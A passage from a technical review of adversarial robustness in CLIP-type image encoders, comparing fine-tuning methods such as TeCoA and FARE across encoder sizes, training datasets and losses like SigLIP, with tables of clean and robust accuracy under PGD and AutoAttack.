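$$\min_{\phi} \sum_i \; \max_{\|z - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_{y_i}))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_k))}}$$

The formula leaves out the multiplier $a$. The fraction is the probability that the encoder assigns to the correct class, as in ordinary zero-shot classification. The inner maximum is reached at the perturbed image $z$ with the lowest such probability, and the outer minimization trains the image encoder to raise the probability on that image while the text encoder stays fixed.

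FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), from Schlarmann and colleagues, trains the encoder to keep the original vector instead:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_i \; \max_{\|z - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x_i)\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_{\mathrm{org}}$ is a frozen copy of the encoder from before fine-tuning. FARE needs no labels or text, because its target for a perturbed image is the vector that the original encoder gives the unperturbed image.

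Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly, so both methods approximate it with PGD. One round of training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of images, usually from ImageNet.
2. Look up their labels (TeCoA), or compute their vectors with the frozen original encoder (FARE).
3. Run PGD against the current encoder to find a perturbation of each image, within the budget, that makes the loss as large as possible.
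4. Adjust the encoder's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.
5. Take the next batch and attack the updated encoder.

FARE's attack has to start from a random point within the budget. In the first round, the encoder and its frozen copy are identical, so the loss and its gradient are zero at the unperturbed image, and PGD would have no direction to follow from there.

Schlarmann and colleagues ran ten PGD steps per image with a step size of 1/255. Each image goes through the encoder about eleven times, ten times for the attack and once for the update. A full run takes 20,000 batches of 128 images, or two passes over ImageNet, which they estimate uses about 0.2% of the compute of OpenAI's original training.

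Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE to avoid two weaknesses of TeCoA. First, TeCoA trains only against the 1,000 text vectors for the ImageNet classes, so it may distort how the encoder represents everything else. Second, cosine similarity ignores the length of the image vector, so TeCoA can change that length arbitrarily. This does no harm in zero-shot classification, but language models such as LLaVA use the vector without normalizing its length.

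They also proved that staying close to the original vector protects every possible caption at once. For any text $t$,

$$\left|\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x), \psi(t))\right| \le \frac{2\,\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\|_2}$$

The proof works for any two image vectors, although they stated the result for an unperturbed image. In the earlier cat photo, the cosine for "cat" was 0.03 higher than the cosine for "dog". If no perturbation within the budget can move the vector by 0.75% of its length, neither cosine can change by 0.015, so the cosine for "cat" must remain higher. The guarantee is very conservative because it assumes that the vector moves in the worst direction for both captions at once.

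L/14 fine-tuned at 2/255 reaches 62.3% robust accuracy on ImageNet with TeCoA and 46.1% with FARE, both under attacks with a budget of 2/255. TeCoA also raises clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2%, because it trains on ImageNet labels and the test is no longer zero-shot. On 13 other datasets, average robust accuracy is nearly equal (43.6% for TeCoA and 43.1% for FARE), but clean accuracy falls from 73.1% to 60.0% under TeCoA and only to 67.0% under FARE. The drop under TeCoA is especially large on Stanford Cars, where clean accuracy falls from 77.9% to 50.1%, compared with a loss of about seven points under FARE.

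### FARE on L/14, H/14 and g/14

*Robustness in Both Domains* applies FARE to H/14 and g/14, again at 2/255, and compares them with the L/14 that Schlarmann and colleagues had already fine-tuned. The survival rate is again the share of images labelled correctly before the attack that are still labelled correctly under it.

| | L/14 | H/14 | g/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in image encoder | 304M | 632M | 1.01B |
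| Original training data | OpenAI's set | LAION-2B | LAION-2B |
| Fine-tuning batches | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Images per batch | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| Fine-tuning images in total | 2.56M | 1.28M | 0.64M |
| Clean accuracy before FARE | 76.4% | 77.2% | 77.8% |
| Clean accuracy after FARE | 74.7% | 76.8% | 73.8% |
| Robust accuracy at 2/255 | 47.6% | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| Survivors | 64% | 63% | 57% |

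At 2/255, a brief adversarial fine-tuning run raises robust accuracy from zero to over 40% at every encoder size. This gain is far larger than any difference between the sizes, even when the encoder triples in size.

H/14's lead of 0.8 points over L/14 is probably meaningless. H/14 labels more clean images correctly, but a slightly smaller share of those are still labelled correctly under attack. The lead is also smaller than the gap between two measurements of the same encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 46.1% robust accuracy for their fine-tuned L/14, and *Robustness in Both Domains* reports 47.6% for the same published weights. Clean scores vary too. g/14 scores higher than H/14 here, but its published ImageNet accuracy is lower (76.7% against 78.0%). Different prompt sentences or a different sample of test images could cause shifts of this size.

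g/14's deficit of about six points is too large to dismiss in the same way. *Robustness in Both Domains* suggests that the smaller batch may be responsible. H/14 and g/14 already had shorter runs because computing power was limited. But because the number of batches was fixed, halving the batch size also halved the number of images, so g/14 trained on half as many images as H/14 and a quarter as many as L/14. The comparison can't separate the effect of noisier updates from that of less training.

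Clean accuracy is only weak evidence here, but an encoder that has had little fine-tuning should keep nearly all of it. H/14 fits this pattern, losing only 0.4 points, but g/14 had the least fine-tuning and lost the most of the three, 4.0 points. The batch explanation is plausible, since noisy updates from small batches could lower both clean and robust accuracy. g/14 may also be harder to train stably, as it was in its original training.

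Differences in the fine-tuning recipe can cause gaps of roughly this size. When Schlarmann and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold for ViT-B/32, its robust accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255 rose from 29.6% to 34.2%, with the architecture and data unchanged. The g/14 encoder had the same learning rate as the other two, even though its batches were half as large. Fine-tuning H/14 with 10,000 batches of 64 would test the batch explanation and take little compute. If H/14's robust accuracy fell to about 42%, the recipe would explain g/14's deficit. If it stayed near 48%, the cause would have to be something about g/14 itself, such as its size or its shorter original training.

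H/14 matched L/14 after half as much fine-tuning. This could be weak evidence that size helps, but it could equally be due to H/14's original training, which used more varied data and over twice as many samples. The results for these three encoders aren't enough to show whether size helps.

The 13 other datasets look better for H/14 at first. Its average robust accuracy is 45.9%, compared with 41.3% for L/14 and 41.7% for g/14. (In these tests, the text encoders had also had adversarial fine-tuning, which on ImageNet changes robust accuracy by about two points at most.) But nearly three quarters of H/14's lead over L/14 comes from just two of the datasets:

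- On Stanford Cars, robust accuracy is 27.8% for L/14, 55.6% for H/14 and 52.1% for g/14. The two LAION-2B encoders were already much better at recognising cars before fine-tuning, at 92% clean accuracy against 77.5%. Since g/14 does no better than H/14, the training data seem a likelier cause than size.
- PCAM asks whether a microscope image of tissue contains a tumour. The fine-tuned encoders score between 50% and 60% on clean images, where guessing would give 50%. An encoder that gave every image the same answer would also score about 50%, and would keep this score under any attack, so robust accuracy on PCAM measures very little.

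Without these two datasets, the averages are 44.3% for L/14, 45.7% for H/14 and 42.1% for g/14. That is close to the ImageNet result.

No published FARE run seems to use an encoder larger than ViT-g/14. *Robustness in Both Domains* leaves out ViT-bigG/14 and the largest EVA-CLIP encoders because of the compute they require. All of these runs are tiny compared with the encoders' original training. ΔCLIP, by contrast, was trained against attacks from the start on web-scale data.

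### From ViT-B to ViT-L with one recipe

The evidence for an effect of size is much stronger among smaller encoders. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's B/32 and L/14 with FARE at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and Croce and colleagues did the same with the three base-sized LAION-2B encoders. Both groups trained for two passes over ImageNet and tested with the same two APGD attacks. These results aren't directly comparable with those for H/14 and g/14, which were trained at half that perturbation budget.

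| Encoder | Original training data | Clean accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Survivors at 4/255 | 13 other datasets at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's set | 62.2% → 51.1% | 29.6% | 14.8% | 29% | 21.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 66.1% → 55.4% | 32.6% | 16.3% | 29% | 21.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 70.1% → 61.2% | 38.9% | 20.0% | 33% | 23.5% |
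| ConvNeXt-B | LAION-2B | 71.8% → 62.6% | 42.3% | 23.4% | 37% | 28.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's set | 74.9% → 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 47% | 32.4% |

(All columns but the last are for ImageNet.)

OpenAI's two encoders offer the cleanest comparison because they had the same original training and Schlarmann and colleagues then gave both the same fine-tuning. L/14's robust accuracy at 4/255 is more than double that of B/32. Most of this difference comes from greater robustness rather than higher clean accuracy, because the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack also rises, from 29% for B/32 to 47% for L/14. Fine-tuning also lowers L/14's clean accuracy less, by 4.5 points compared with 11 for B/32.

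The recipe doesn't obviously favour L/14. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the learning rate on B/32, where a full search was feasible, and reused it for L/14. They selected it for good performance across many datasets, although a higher rate would have made B/32 more robust on ImageNet. Even at that higher rate, B/32 reached only 20.2% at 4/255, far below L/14's 33.3%.

But L/14 has smaller patches as well as more weights. The two LAION-2B vision transformers, B/16 and B/32, have about the same number of weights, so comparing them suggests how much patch size alone might contribute. At 2/255, B/16 scores 6.3 points higher than B/32. If OpenAI's encoders behave similarly, smaller patches could account for about a quarter of L/14's 23-point lead over B/32 at 2/255. Much of the rest probably comes from L/14's greater depth and width.

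Without fine-tuning, the order was reversed, and OpenAI's ordinary B/16 encoder was easier to fool than its B/32 at 1/255. One possible explanation is that smaller patches let an encoder pick up finer detail, which in ordinary training may include fragile pixel patterns. Adversarial fine-tuning may then suppress those patterns while leaving the useful detail. Nobody has tested this directly. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to predict the robustness of a fine-tuned encoder from measurements of the ordinary one.

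The two B/32 encoders in the table have the same architecture but different original training sets, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of training data. After fine-tuning, the LAION-2B version has higher clean accuracy, but the share of survivors at 4/255 is 29% for both. On the 13 other datasets, the LAION-2B version is slightly less robust. For this pair at least, changing the training set did little for robustness beyond improving clean accuracy, which makes it less likely that data explain L/14's advantage over B/16.

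ConvNeXt-B is about the same size as the ViT-B encoders but more robust than either, so architecture also matters. When fine-tuned with TeCoA instead of FARE, it nearly matches L/14 on the 13 datasets other than ImageNet at 4/255 (31.8% against 31.9%) and is slightly ahead at 2/255 (44.1% against 42.3%). L/14 keeps a clear lead only on ImageNet, which supplied the training images and labels. For other kinds of images, a better architecture may therefore improve robustness as much as having 3.5 times as many weights.

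The training budget affects robust accuracy far more than the step from L/14 to H/14 does. Raising L/14's training budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lifts its robust accuracy at 2/255 from 46.1% to 52.4%, above the 48.4% of the H/14 fine-tuned at 2/255. However, L/14's clean accuracy drops from 74.2% to 70.4%. A comparison between sizes is therefore fair only if all the encoders had the same training budget.

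### Smaller gains at 1/255

*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* also compares sizes, but with fine-tuning and testing at 1/255. Its new method uses a tree of categories. While ordinary TeCoA attacks a photo of a wolf only on the label "wolf", this method also attacks broader labels, such as "canine" and "mammal", and trains the encoder to resist all of these attacks together. The study compares it with TeCoA, FARE, PMG-FT and AoS. PMG-FT adds a penalty on changes to the encoder's features, and AoS makes heavy use of altered copies of images and texts.

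The figures below are averages over ImageNet and 14 other datasets. The last two columns give the increase in robust accuracy from ViT-B/32 to a ViT-L, in percentage points.

| Method | ViT-B/32: clean → AutoAttack | ViT-L: clean → AutoAttack | Gain under PGD | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6% → 37.6% | 66.4% → 38.4% | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| PMG-FT | 57.4% → 38.1% | 67.1% → 38.9% | 3.9 | 0.8 |
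| FARE | 59.7% → 37.2% | 67.7% → 39.6% | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| AoS | 61.7% → 42.2% | 68.4% → 43.5% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Hierarchical method | 62.1% → 42.7% | 68.4% → 44.3% | 2.1 | 1.5 |

ViT-L is more robust than ViT-B/32 with every method, the same direction as in the results at larger budgets. But the gains in robustness are very small, while clean accuracy rises by 6 to 14 points. ViT-L therefore has a smaller share of correct predictions that stay correct under attack in every row. With TeCoA, this share is about 71% for ViT-B/32 and 58% for ViT-L. A ResNet-50 is less robust than both, with 27% to 32% accuracy under AutoAttack.

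Testing with PGD alone would have greatly overstated the benefit of size. Under 20-step PGD, TeCoA gains 4.0 points from the larger encoder, but four fifths of that gain disappears under AutoAttack. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers TeCoA's score by 4.4 points for ViT-L but only 1.3 points for ViT-B/32.

The strength of the training attack is one possible reason that the share of survivors rose so much with size in the work of Schlarmann and colleagues but fell here. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* uses three PGD steps during fine-tuning. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten because they suspected that a stronger attack was needed to compensate for such short training. Training against a weak attack can produce an encoder that resists similar attacks but not stronger ones, and the widening gap between PGD and AutoAttack for ViT-L is consistent with this.

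The results for ViT-B/32 also suggest that the recipes differ in strength. After FARE at 4/255, its average robust accuracy at the same budget is 13.4% under the full AutoAttack in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, and 21.9% under AutoAttack's first two attacks in Schlarmann and colleagues' evaluation. The full AutoAttack is somewhat stronger, and the two evaluations use overlapping but not identical datasets, so training may account for only part of the difference. If the explanation is right, a larger encoder brings a large gain in robustness only when the training attack is strong enough. Fine-tuning B/32 and L/14 with three, five and ten attack steps, and evaluating them all with AutoAttack, would test this.

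### A task on which the larger encoder does worse

Croce and colleagues used fine-tuned encoders to judge which images look alike. For NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgements, people chose which of two images looked more like a reference image. An encoder makes this choice by comparing cosine similarities between image vectors, without any text. The attacker perturbs the reference image by up to 4/255 to reverse the encoder's choice.

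| Encoder | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy after FARE | Robust accuracy after FARE | Robust accuracy after TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 91.1% | 71.8% | 79.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 90.6% | 71.5% | 79.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 90.6% | 74.3% | 81.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 87.2% | 65.4% | 74.9% |

All four ordinary encoders score 0.0% under attack. Adversarial fine-tuning improves even their clean accuracy on this task, although it lowers clean accuracy on classification. Croce and colleagues suggest that it suppresses features that mean little to people, leaving those closer to the ones people use.

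L/14 is the least robust of the four after fine-tuning, by at least four points with either objective. It also ranks last on BAPPS, a second set of human judgements about distorted image patches, where its robust accuracy after FARE is 14.2% and the others reach 19% to 20%. In the ImageNet comparison, which used the same kinds of fine-tuned encoders, L/14 came first by a wide margin.

A weak attack is unlikely to explain the ranking. When Croce and colleagues increased the attack on the FARE version of ConvNeXt-B from 50 to 1,000 iterations, its robust accuracy on NIGHTS stayed at 74.3%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found no further errors in 5,000 tries per image.

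The training data might explain part of it. L/14 was trained on OpenAI's set and the other three on LAION-2B, and L/14 was the weakest on clean images even before fine-tuning. A fine-tuned B/32 trained on OpenAI's set would be a good control, but Croce and colleagues didn't include one. L/14's large lead on ImageNet doesn't carry over to judging similarity, so a robustness ranking based on classification may be wrong for an image search engine or a filter that detects near-copies.

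## Changing the training data or the loss: LAION, DataComp, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP

For ViT-B/32, switching from OpenAI's data to LAION-2B barely changed robustness. Both versions scored 0.0% on ImageNet under attack at 2/255, and after the same adversarial fine-tuning, the same share of their correct answers held up under attack. But both encoders were trained on broadly similar web data with the same softmax loss. Later developers filtered the data more strictly, replaced the loss, or started from a pretrained image network.

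### What the newer recipes change

An image's flip distance is roughly its margin divided by the margin's sensitivity to the pixels. A new training recipe could increase this distance by widening margins or lowering sensitivity, but none of the recipes below penalises sensitivity directly.

Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B doesn't change the loss function. Training covers more objects and captions, which may widen the encoder's margins. But the training images are still unmodified web photos, apart from random cropping, so two encoders could reach the same loss value and differ greatly in their sensitivity to adversarial perturbations.

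Filtering changes which pairs the encoder is trained on. DataComp-1B contains the pairs from a pool of 12.8 billion that passed two tests: OpenAI's L/14 had to score the image and text as a good match, and the image had to resemble images in ImageNet. DFN's filter is a small CLIP-type model trained on high-quality pairs. Training on captions that fit their images should produce cleaner distinctions, so filtering might well widen margins, and selecting images that resemble ImageNet should help on ImageNet in particular. However, these filters are themselves ordinary encoders, so a fragile pixel pattern that raises a filter's score also raises the chance that the pair stays in the dataset.

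There is good evidence that the choice of training data affects robustness to natural distribution shifts, as distinct from adversarial attacks. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compares six public sources of image-text pairs and finds that mixing sources tends to make a model less robust to these shifts than training on the best source alone.

Google researchers introduced SigLIP in 2023. Its loss averages over the yes-or-no judgements on all the pairings in a batch:

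$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(a s_{ij}+b)}}$$

As before, $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, and $a$ is a learned multiplier. The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and −1 for a wrong one, and $b$ is a learned bias. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Training starts at $a = 10$ and $b = -10$, which gives an unrelated pair with a similarity near 0 a match probability of about 0.00005. A low starting probability is sensible because nearly all pairings in a batch are wrong.

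In zero-shot classification, every class gets the same bias, so it cancels out of the flip distance, as the multiplier does. The sigmoid loss can therefore affect flip distances only through the weights learned in training.

EVA-CLIP keeps the contrastive loss but starts from a pretrained vision transformer. During pretraining, the transformer receives an image with many patches hidden and learns to predict the vectors that a frozen CLIP-type encoder gives to those patches. This is a little like FARE, except that EVA hides patches at random instead of searching for the most harmful small change. An encoder can handle missing patches well and still be very sensitive to a faint pattern spread over the whole image. The newer EVA-CLIP encoders also change the transformer's internal layers, so their architecture differs slightly from that of a CLIP encoder with the same size label.

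SigLIP 2, from 2025, probably comes closest to penalising sensitivity to changes in the image. Late in training, it adds a loss term that pulls the encoder's output for part of an image towards its output for the whole image. But here too the changes are random crops rather than attacks.

### White-box results for named encoders

*CLIPure* (2025) proposes a defence and also reports results for 13 encoders without it. All 13 scored 0.0% accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images attacked with the two kinds of APGD from AutoAttack, run for 100 iterations at 4/255. They include two sizes of EVA-CLIP, two sizes of CLIPA (which reduces training compute by using shrunken images for most of the training) and CoCa, which is trained to write captions as well as match them to images. Even ViT-bigG/14, the largest OpenCLIP encoder, had no measurable robustness at this perturbation size.

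Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, attacked a retrieval task instead. For each of 1,000 Flickr30k photos, the encoder has to rank one of the photo's own five captions first. Their attack used 20 PGD steps at 2/255 to lower the photo's similarity to those five captions.

The table lists these results alongside the earlier ViT-B/32 pair. *CLIPure* does not name its training sets, so its rows give the most likely ones, based on clean accuracy and which encoders are public.

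| Encoder | Training data | Task | Attack | Budget | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's set | ImageNet | APGD (two kinds) | 2/255 | 62.2% → 0.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | ImageNet | APGD (two kinds) | 2/255 | 66.1% → 0.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's set (likely) | ImageNet | APGD (two kinds) | 4/255 | 68.1% → 0.0% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B and COYO-700M (likely) | ImageNet | APGD (two kinds) | 4/255 | 74.6% → 0.0% |
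| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's set (likely) | ImageNet | APGD (two kinds) | 4/255 | 74.9% → 0.0% |
| CLIPA ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (likely) | ImageNet | APGD (two kinds) | 4/255 | 79.0% → 0.0% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B and COYO-700M (likely) | ImageNet | APGD (two kinds) | 4/255 | 81.0% → 0.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's set | Flickr30k | PGD, 20 steps | 2/255 | 82.6% → 0.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | Flickr30k | PGD, 20 steps | 2/255 | 88.3% → 1.0% |
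| CoCa ViT-L/14 | Not named | Flickr30k | PGD, 20 steps | 2/255 | 89.1% → 6.9% |

The three L/14 encoders differ by six points in clean accuracy, but all score zero under attack. As before, a modest improvement in robustness could go undetected. If flip distances are log-normal, as assumed earlier, an encoder with a median flip distance of about 0.6/255, twice the estimate for OpenAI's L/14, could still misclassify all 1,000 images at 4/255.

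The retrieval scores aren't quite zero, and SigLIP's is higher than CLIP's. After the attack, SigLIP still matches 10 photos to a correct caption, and CLIP matches 3. On COCO, a similar test with 5,000 photos, the counts are 24 and 5. The gap is too consistent to be chance, but it may be due more to the attack than to the encoders. The attack lowers an image's similarity to its own captions, which is an indirect way to make another caption score higher, and 20 steps is short. In the classification tests by Cui and colleagues, a 20-iteration attack at 2/255 left CLIP's ViT-B/32 with 0.27% accuracy on ImageNet, where longer runs had left 0.0%.

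CoCa's 6.9% is harder to dismiss as a leftover. But CoCa, the only L/14 model in this test, differs from the others in both size and loss. Running the same attack on an ordinary CLIP L/14 would roughly separate the effects of the two.

Croce and colleagues attacked two ViT-B/32 encoders that other researchers had tuned, without adversarial images, to match human judgements of image similarity. At 4/255, the one from OpenCLIP kept 1.8% accuracy and the one from OpenAI kept 0.1%. A third ViT-B/32, which Croce and colleagues tuned themselves from the LAION-2B version, kept 0.5%, so differences in tuning may account for much of the gap between the first two.

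### SigLIP and CLIP after the same adversarial fine-tuning

Differences between encoders are easier to measure once the encoders have some robustness. Cui and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 and SigLIP ViT-B/16 with eight different methods on CC3M, a set of about 3 million captioned web images. They tested zero-shot classification on 16 datasets at 2/255, using the two kinds of APGD with 20 iterations each. Five of the methods are below. AGFT trains the encoder towards the original model's softened predictions. TRAG, their own method, penalises movement of the image vector, most heavily in the directions in which small changes to a class name would move the text vector. PMG-AFT appeared earlier as PMG-FT.

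| Method | CLIP: clean → robust | SigLIP: clean → robust | CLIP survivors | SigLIP survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 50.9% → 25.9% | 58.9% → 28.5% | 51% | 48% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.5% → 32.5% | 59.2% → 34.5% | 58% | 58% |
| FARE | 59.4% → 30.1% | 68.5% → 38.7% | 51% | 57% |
| AGFT | 56.9% → 33.9% | 65.8% → 40.9% | 60% | 62% |
| TRAG | 61.8% → 35.1% | 70.7% → 43.8% | 57% | 62% |

SigLIP has higher robust accuracy with all eight methods, by 2 to 9 points. Much of that lead comes from higher clean accuracy. The share of correct answers that stay correct under attack is clearly higher for SigLIP only with some methods. The largest gains, about four to six points, come with FARE, TRAG and a third method, all of which keep the image vector close to the original encoder's. With TeCoA, which has no such constraint, SigLIP's share is slightly lower. A plausible explanation is that SigLIP starts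 with better image vectors and benefits when fine-tuning preserves them.

Replacing CLIP's B/16 with SigLIP's raised average robust accuracy under FARE by 8.6 points while staying in the same size class. Replacing it with CLIP's L/14 raised accuracy by 12.3 points in the same study, though that comparison used ImageNet as the fine-tuning data. So the original training can matter nearly as much as a large increase in size, at least after adversarial fine-tuning.

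SigLIP was originally trained on WebLI, a far larger dataset than OpenAI's, and with a different loss, so it is unclear which difference explains its lead. The results by dataset suggest that it was the data. With TRAG, over half of SigLIP's total lead comes from four of the 16 datasets: Stanford Cars, Flowers102, and the sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. On Stanford Cars, robust accuracy is 43.7% for SigLIP and 17.5% for CLIP, while on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 the two are within 1.3 points of each other. Encoders trained on LAION-2B with the softmax loss had a similar advantage on cars. If the sigmoid loss made encoders less sensitive to pixels in general, the gain would probably be more even across datasets.

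SigLIP's results are less favourable on retrieval. When Cui and colleagues attacked the same fine-tuned encoders on Flickr30k, SigLIP matched images to captions less often than CLIP with six of the eight fine-tuning methods, for example 39.4% against 45.0% with TeCoA. On COCO, SigLIP was ahead with all eight. The Flickr30k results are evidence against a general advantage in robustness.

### Why similarity scores can't rank SigLIP against CLIP

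Attackers often pick a target text, such as "ship", and alter an image so that its vector moves towards the text's vector. Encoders could be compared by how similar the attacked image becomes to the target. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, tested whether that similarity is meaningful outside the encoder under attack. They sort the possible claims about an attack into levels of evidence and measure two of those levels.

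The lower rung is victim-space target similarity (VTS), the cosine similarity between the attacked image and the target text in the encoder under attack. The higher one is independent target evidence (ITE), which comes from a separate judge, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. If $z_c$ is the judge's score for class $c$, the margin of the target class $a$ is

$$m_a = z_a - \log\Big(\operatorname{mean}_{c \neq a}\, e^{z_c}\Big)$$

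ITE is the rise in this margin from the original image $x$ to the attacked image $x'$, minus the average rise for 16 randomly chosen other classes $a'$:

$$\mathrm{ITE} = \big[m_a(x') - m_a(x)\big] - \operatorname{mean}_{a'}\big[m_{a'}(x') - m_{a'}(x)\big]$$

If the attack raises the judge's margin for "ship" by 3 and the margins for random classes by 1 on average, the ITE is 2. The subtraction removes changes caused only by damage to the image. For comparison, Yang and Zhou blended images half-and-half with a real photo of the target class, which gave an ITE of about 5.4.

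They ran a 20-step attack on six encoders at budgets of 4/255, 16/255 and 64/255, attacking 300 images per encoder at each budget. Two of the encoders were the ordinary CLIP ViT-B/32 and SigLIP ViT-B/16. The other four were adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP ViT-B/32, including one trained with TRADES, a loss that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions under attack.

| Encoder | ITE at 4/255 | ITE at 16/255 | ITE at 64/255 | VTS at 4/255 | VTS at 16/255 | VTS at 64/255 |
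|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| SigLIP, ordinary | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| CLIP with FARE | 0.33 | 2.31 | 3.29 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 0.28 | 2.97 | 4.98 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| CLIP with PMG | 0.39 | 3.07 | 4.90 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| CLIP with TRADES | 0.37 | 2.87 | 4.30 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

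At 4/255, every ITE is close to zero, so this budget does not distinguish the encoders. At the two larger budgets, the adversarially fine-tuned encoders have much higher ITEs than the others. To move such an encoder towards "ship", the attack has to add something that a second network, the judge, also recognises as ship-like. Ordinary CLIP encoders and SigLIP respond to patterns that barely move the judge towards the target class. After the attack at 64/255, the judge ranked the target among its top five classes for 27% of the images with TeCoA, 2% with ordinary CLIP and 1% with SigLIP.

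ITE is only indirect evidence about SigLIP's robustness, because it does not measure robust accuracy. A low ITE could also come from an attack that barely changed the encoder's output. Yang and Zhou repeated the test with stronger attacks on ordinary CLIP, FARE and TeCoA, but not on SigLIP.

A low VTS does not seem to be a reliable sign of robustness, even though ordinary CLIP has by far the highest VTS among the five versions of CLIP. SigLIP has the lowest VTS of all six encoders at 64/255, below every adversarially trained one, but its ITE and its score of 1.0% on Flickr30k at a budget 32 times smaller suggest that it is not the most robust. Across the six encoders at 64/255, Yang and Zhou found essentially no rank correlation between VTS and ITE (0.03).

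The losses help explain why. Adding 0.1 to every similarity leaves the softmax loss unchanged, so that loss does not fix what counts as a high similarity. The sigmoid loss has a bias that does fix it. With a multiplier of 100 and a bias of −12 (made-up but plausible values), a similarity of 0.12 gives even odds of a match, and 0.28 makes a match nearly certain. In CLIP, 0.28 can be an unremarkable score, about what the cat photo got with its correct caption.

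VTS is unreliable even within ordinary CLIP. A 100-step PGD attack at 64/255 raised CLIP's VTS from 0.49 to 0.63, while its ITE fell from 0.75 to 0.61. Robust accuracy and flip distance avoid this problem because they depend only on which class scores highest.

Yang and Zhou caution that SigLIP differs from the CLIP encoders in objective, scale and training recipe, so their comparison does not isolate a cause. SigLIP's low ITE shows only that this combination of loss, data and patch size did not produce the behaviour that adversarial training produces. It is not evidence that the sigmoid loss is useless for robustness.

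### Comparisons without a published number

Several of the most informative white-box comparisons at standard budgets appear to be missing from the literature:

- LAION-400M against LAION-2B, with the same architecture;
- DFN against any other training set, with the same architecture;
- the sigmoid loss against the softmax loss, on the same data;
- ordinary SigLIP on ImageNet classification, and SigLIP 2 on any task.

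The first would take little compute, because the encoders are already public. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) compares ViT-B/16 encoders trained on OpenAI's dataset, LAION-400M and LAION-2B. Their average accuracy on eight natural distribution shifts is 48.8%, 50.2% and 53.5%, respectively. Measuring flip distances on the images that all three encoders label correctly would show whether worst-case robustness follows the same order.

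Weaker tests provide some evidence that data selection matters. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that four ViT-L/14 encoders differ in robustness to image changes made without gradients, and attributes this more to careful curation than to data volume. Other researchers have tried transfer attacks on SigLIP and EVA-CLIP. Neither kind of test measures how small a perturbation an attacker with the weights would need.

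SigLIP 2 does handle naturally difficult images well. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 models on photos of objects with misleading labels stuck to them, on ImageNet-A (unaltered photos that ResNet-50 networks got wrong), and on generated images of animals in odd scenes. SigLIP 2 did best in nearly every scenario. But these images were not computed from SigLIP 2's own gradients, so the audit doesn't show how well it would resist a white-box attack. The adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders did worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A and on the mislabelled objects, although they are far harder to fool with small pixel changes.

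## Thirty-six models under image changes that use no gradients

Under attack at standard budgets, every ordinary encoder covered so far scored at or near zero on ImageNet, whatever its size or training data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, seems to contradict this, with fitted formulas in which attacks succeed less often as models and training sets grow. This is the strongest published claim that scale brings robustness, but it rests on a different kind of attack, which uses no gradients and has no budget.

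### The models and the six kinds of change

Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models on ImageNet. Sixteen are CLIP-type encoders: twelve CLIP models, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, and four versions of SigLIP. Most of the others learned from ImageNet labels or from images without text. They include four sizes of DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained on 142 million selected images without captions.

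The models have between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, and their training sets range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, though the 22 billion figure, for WebLI, seems to count captions as well as images. The CLIP models classify zero-shot, while most of the others have a classifier trained on ImageNet labels.

The image changes fall into six categories, with 24 variants in all:

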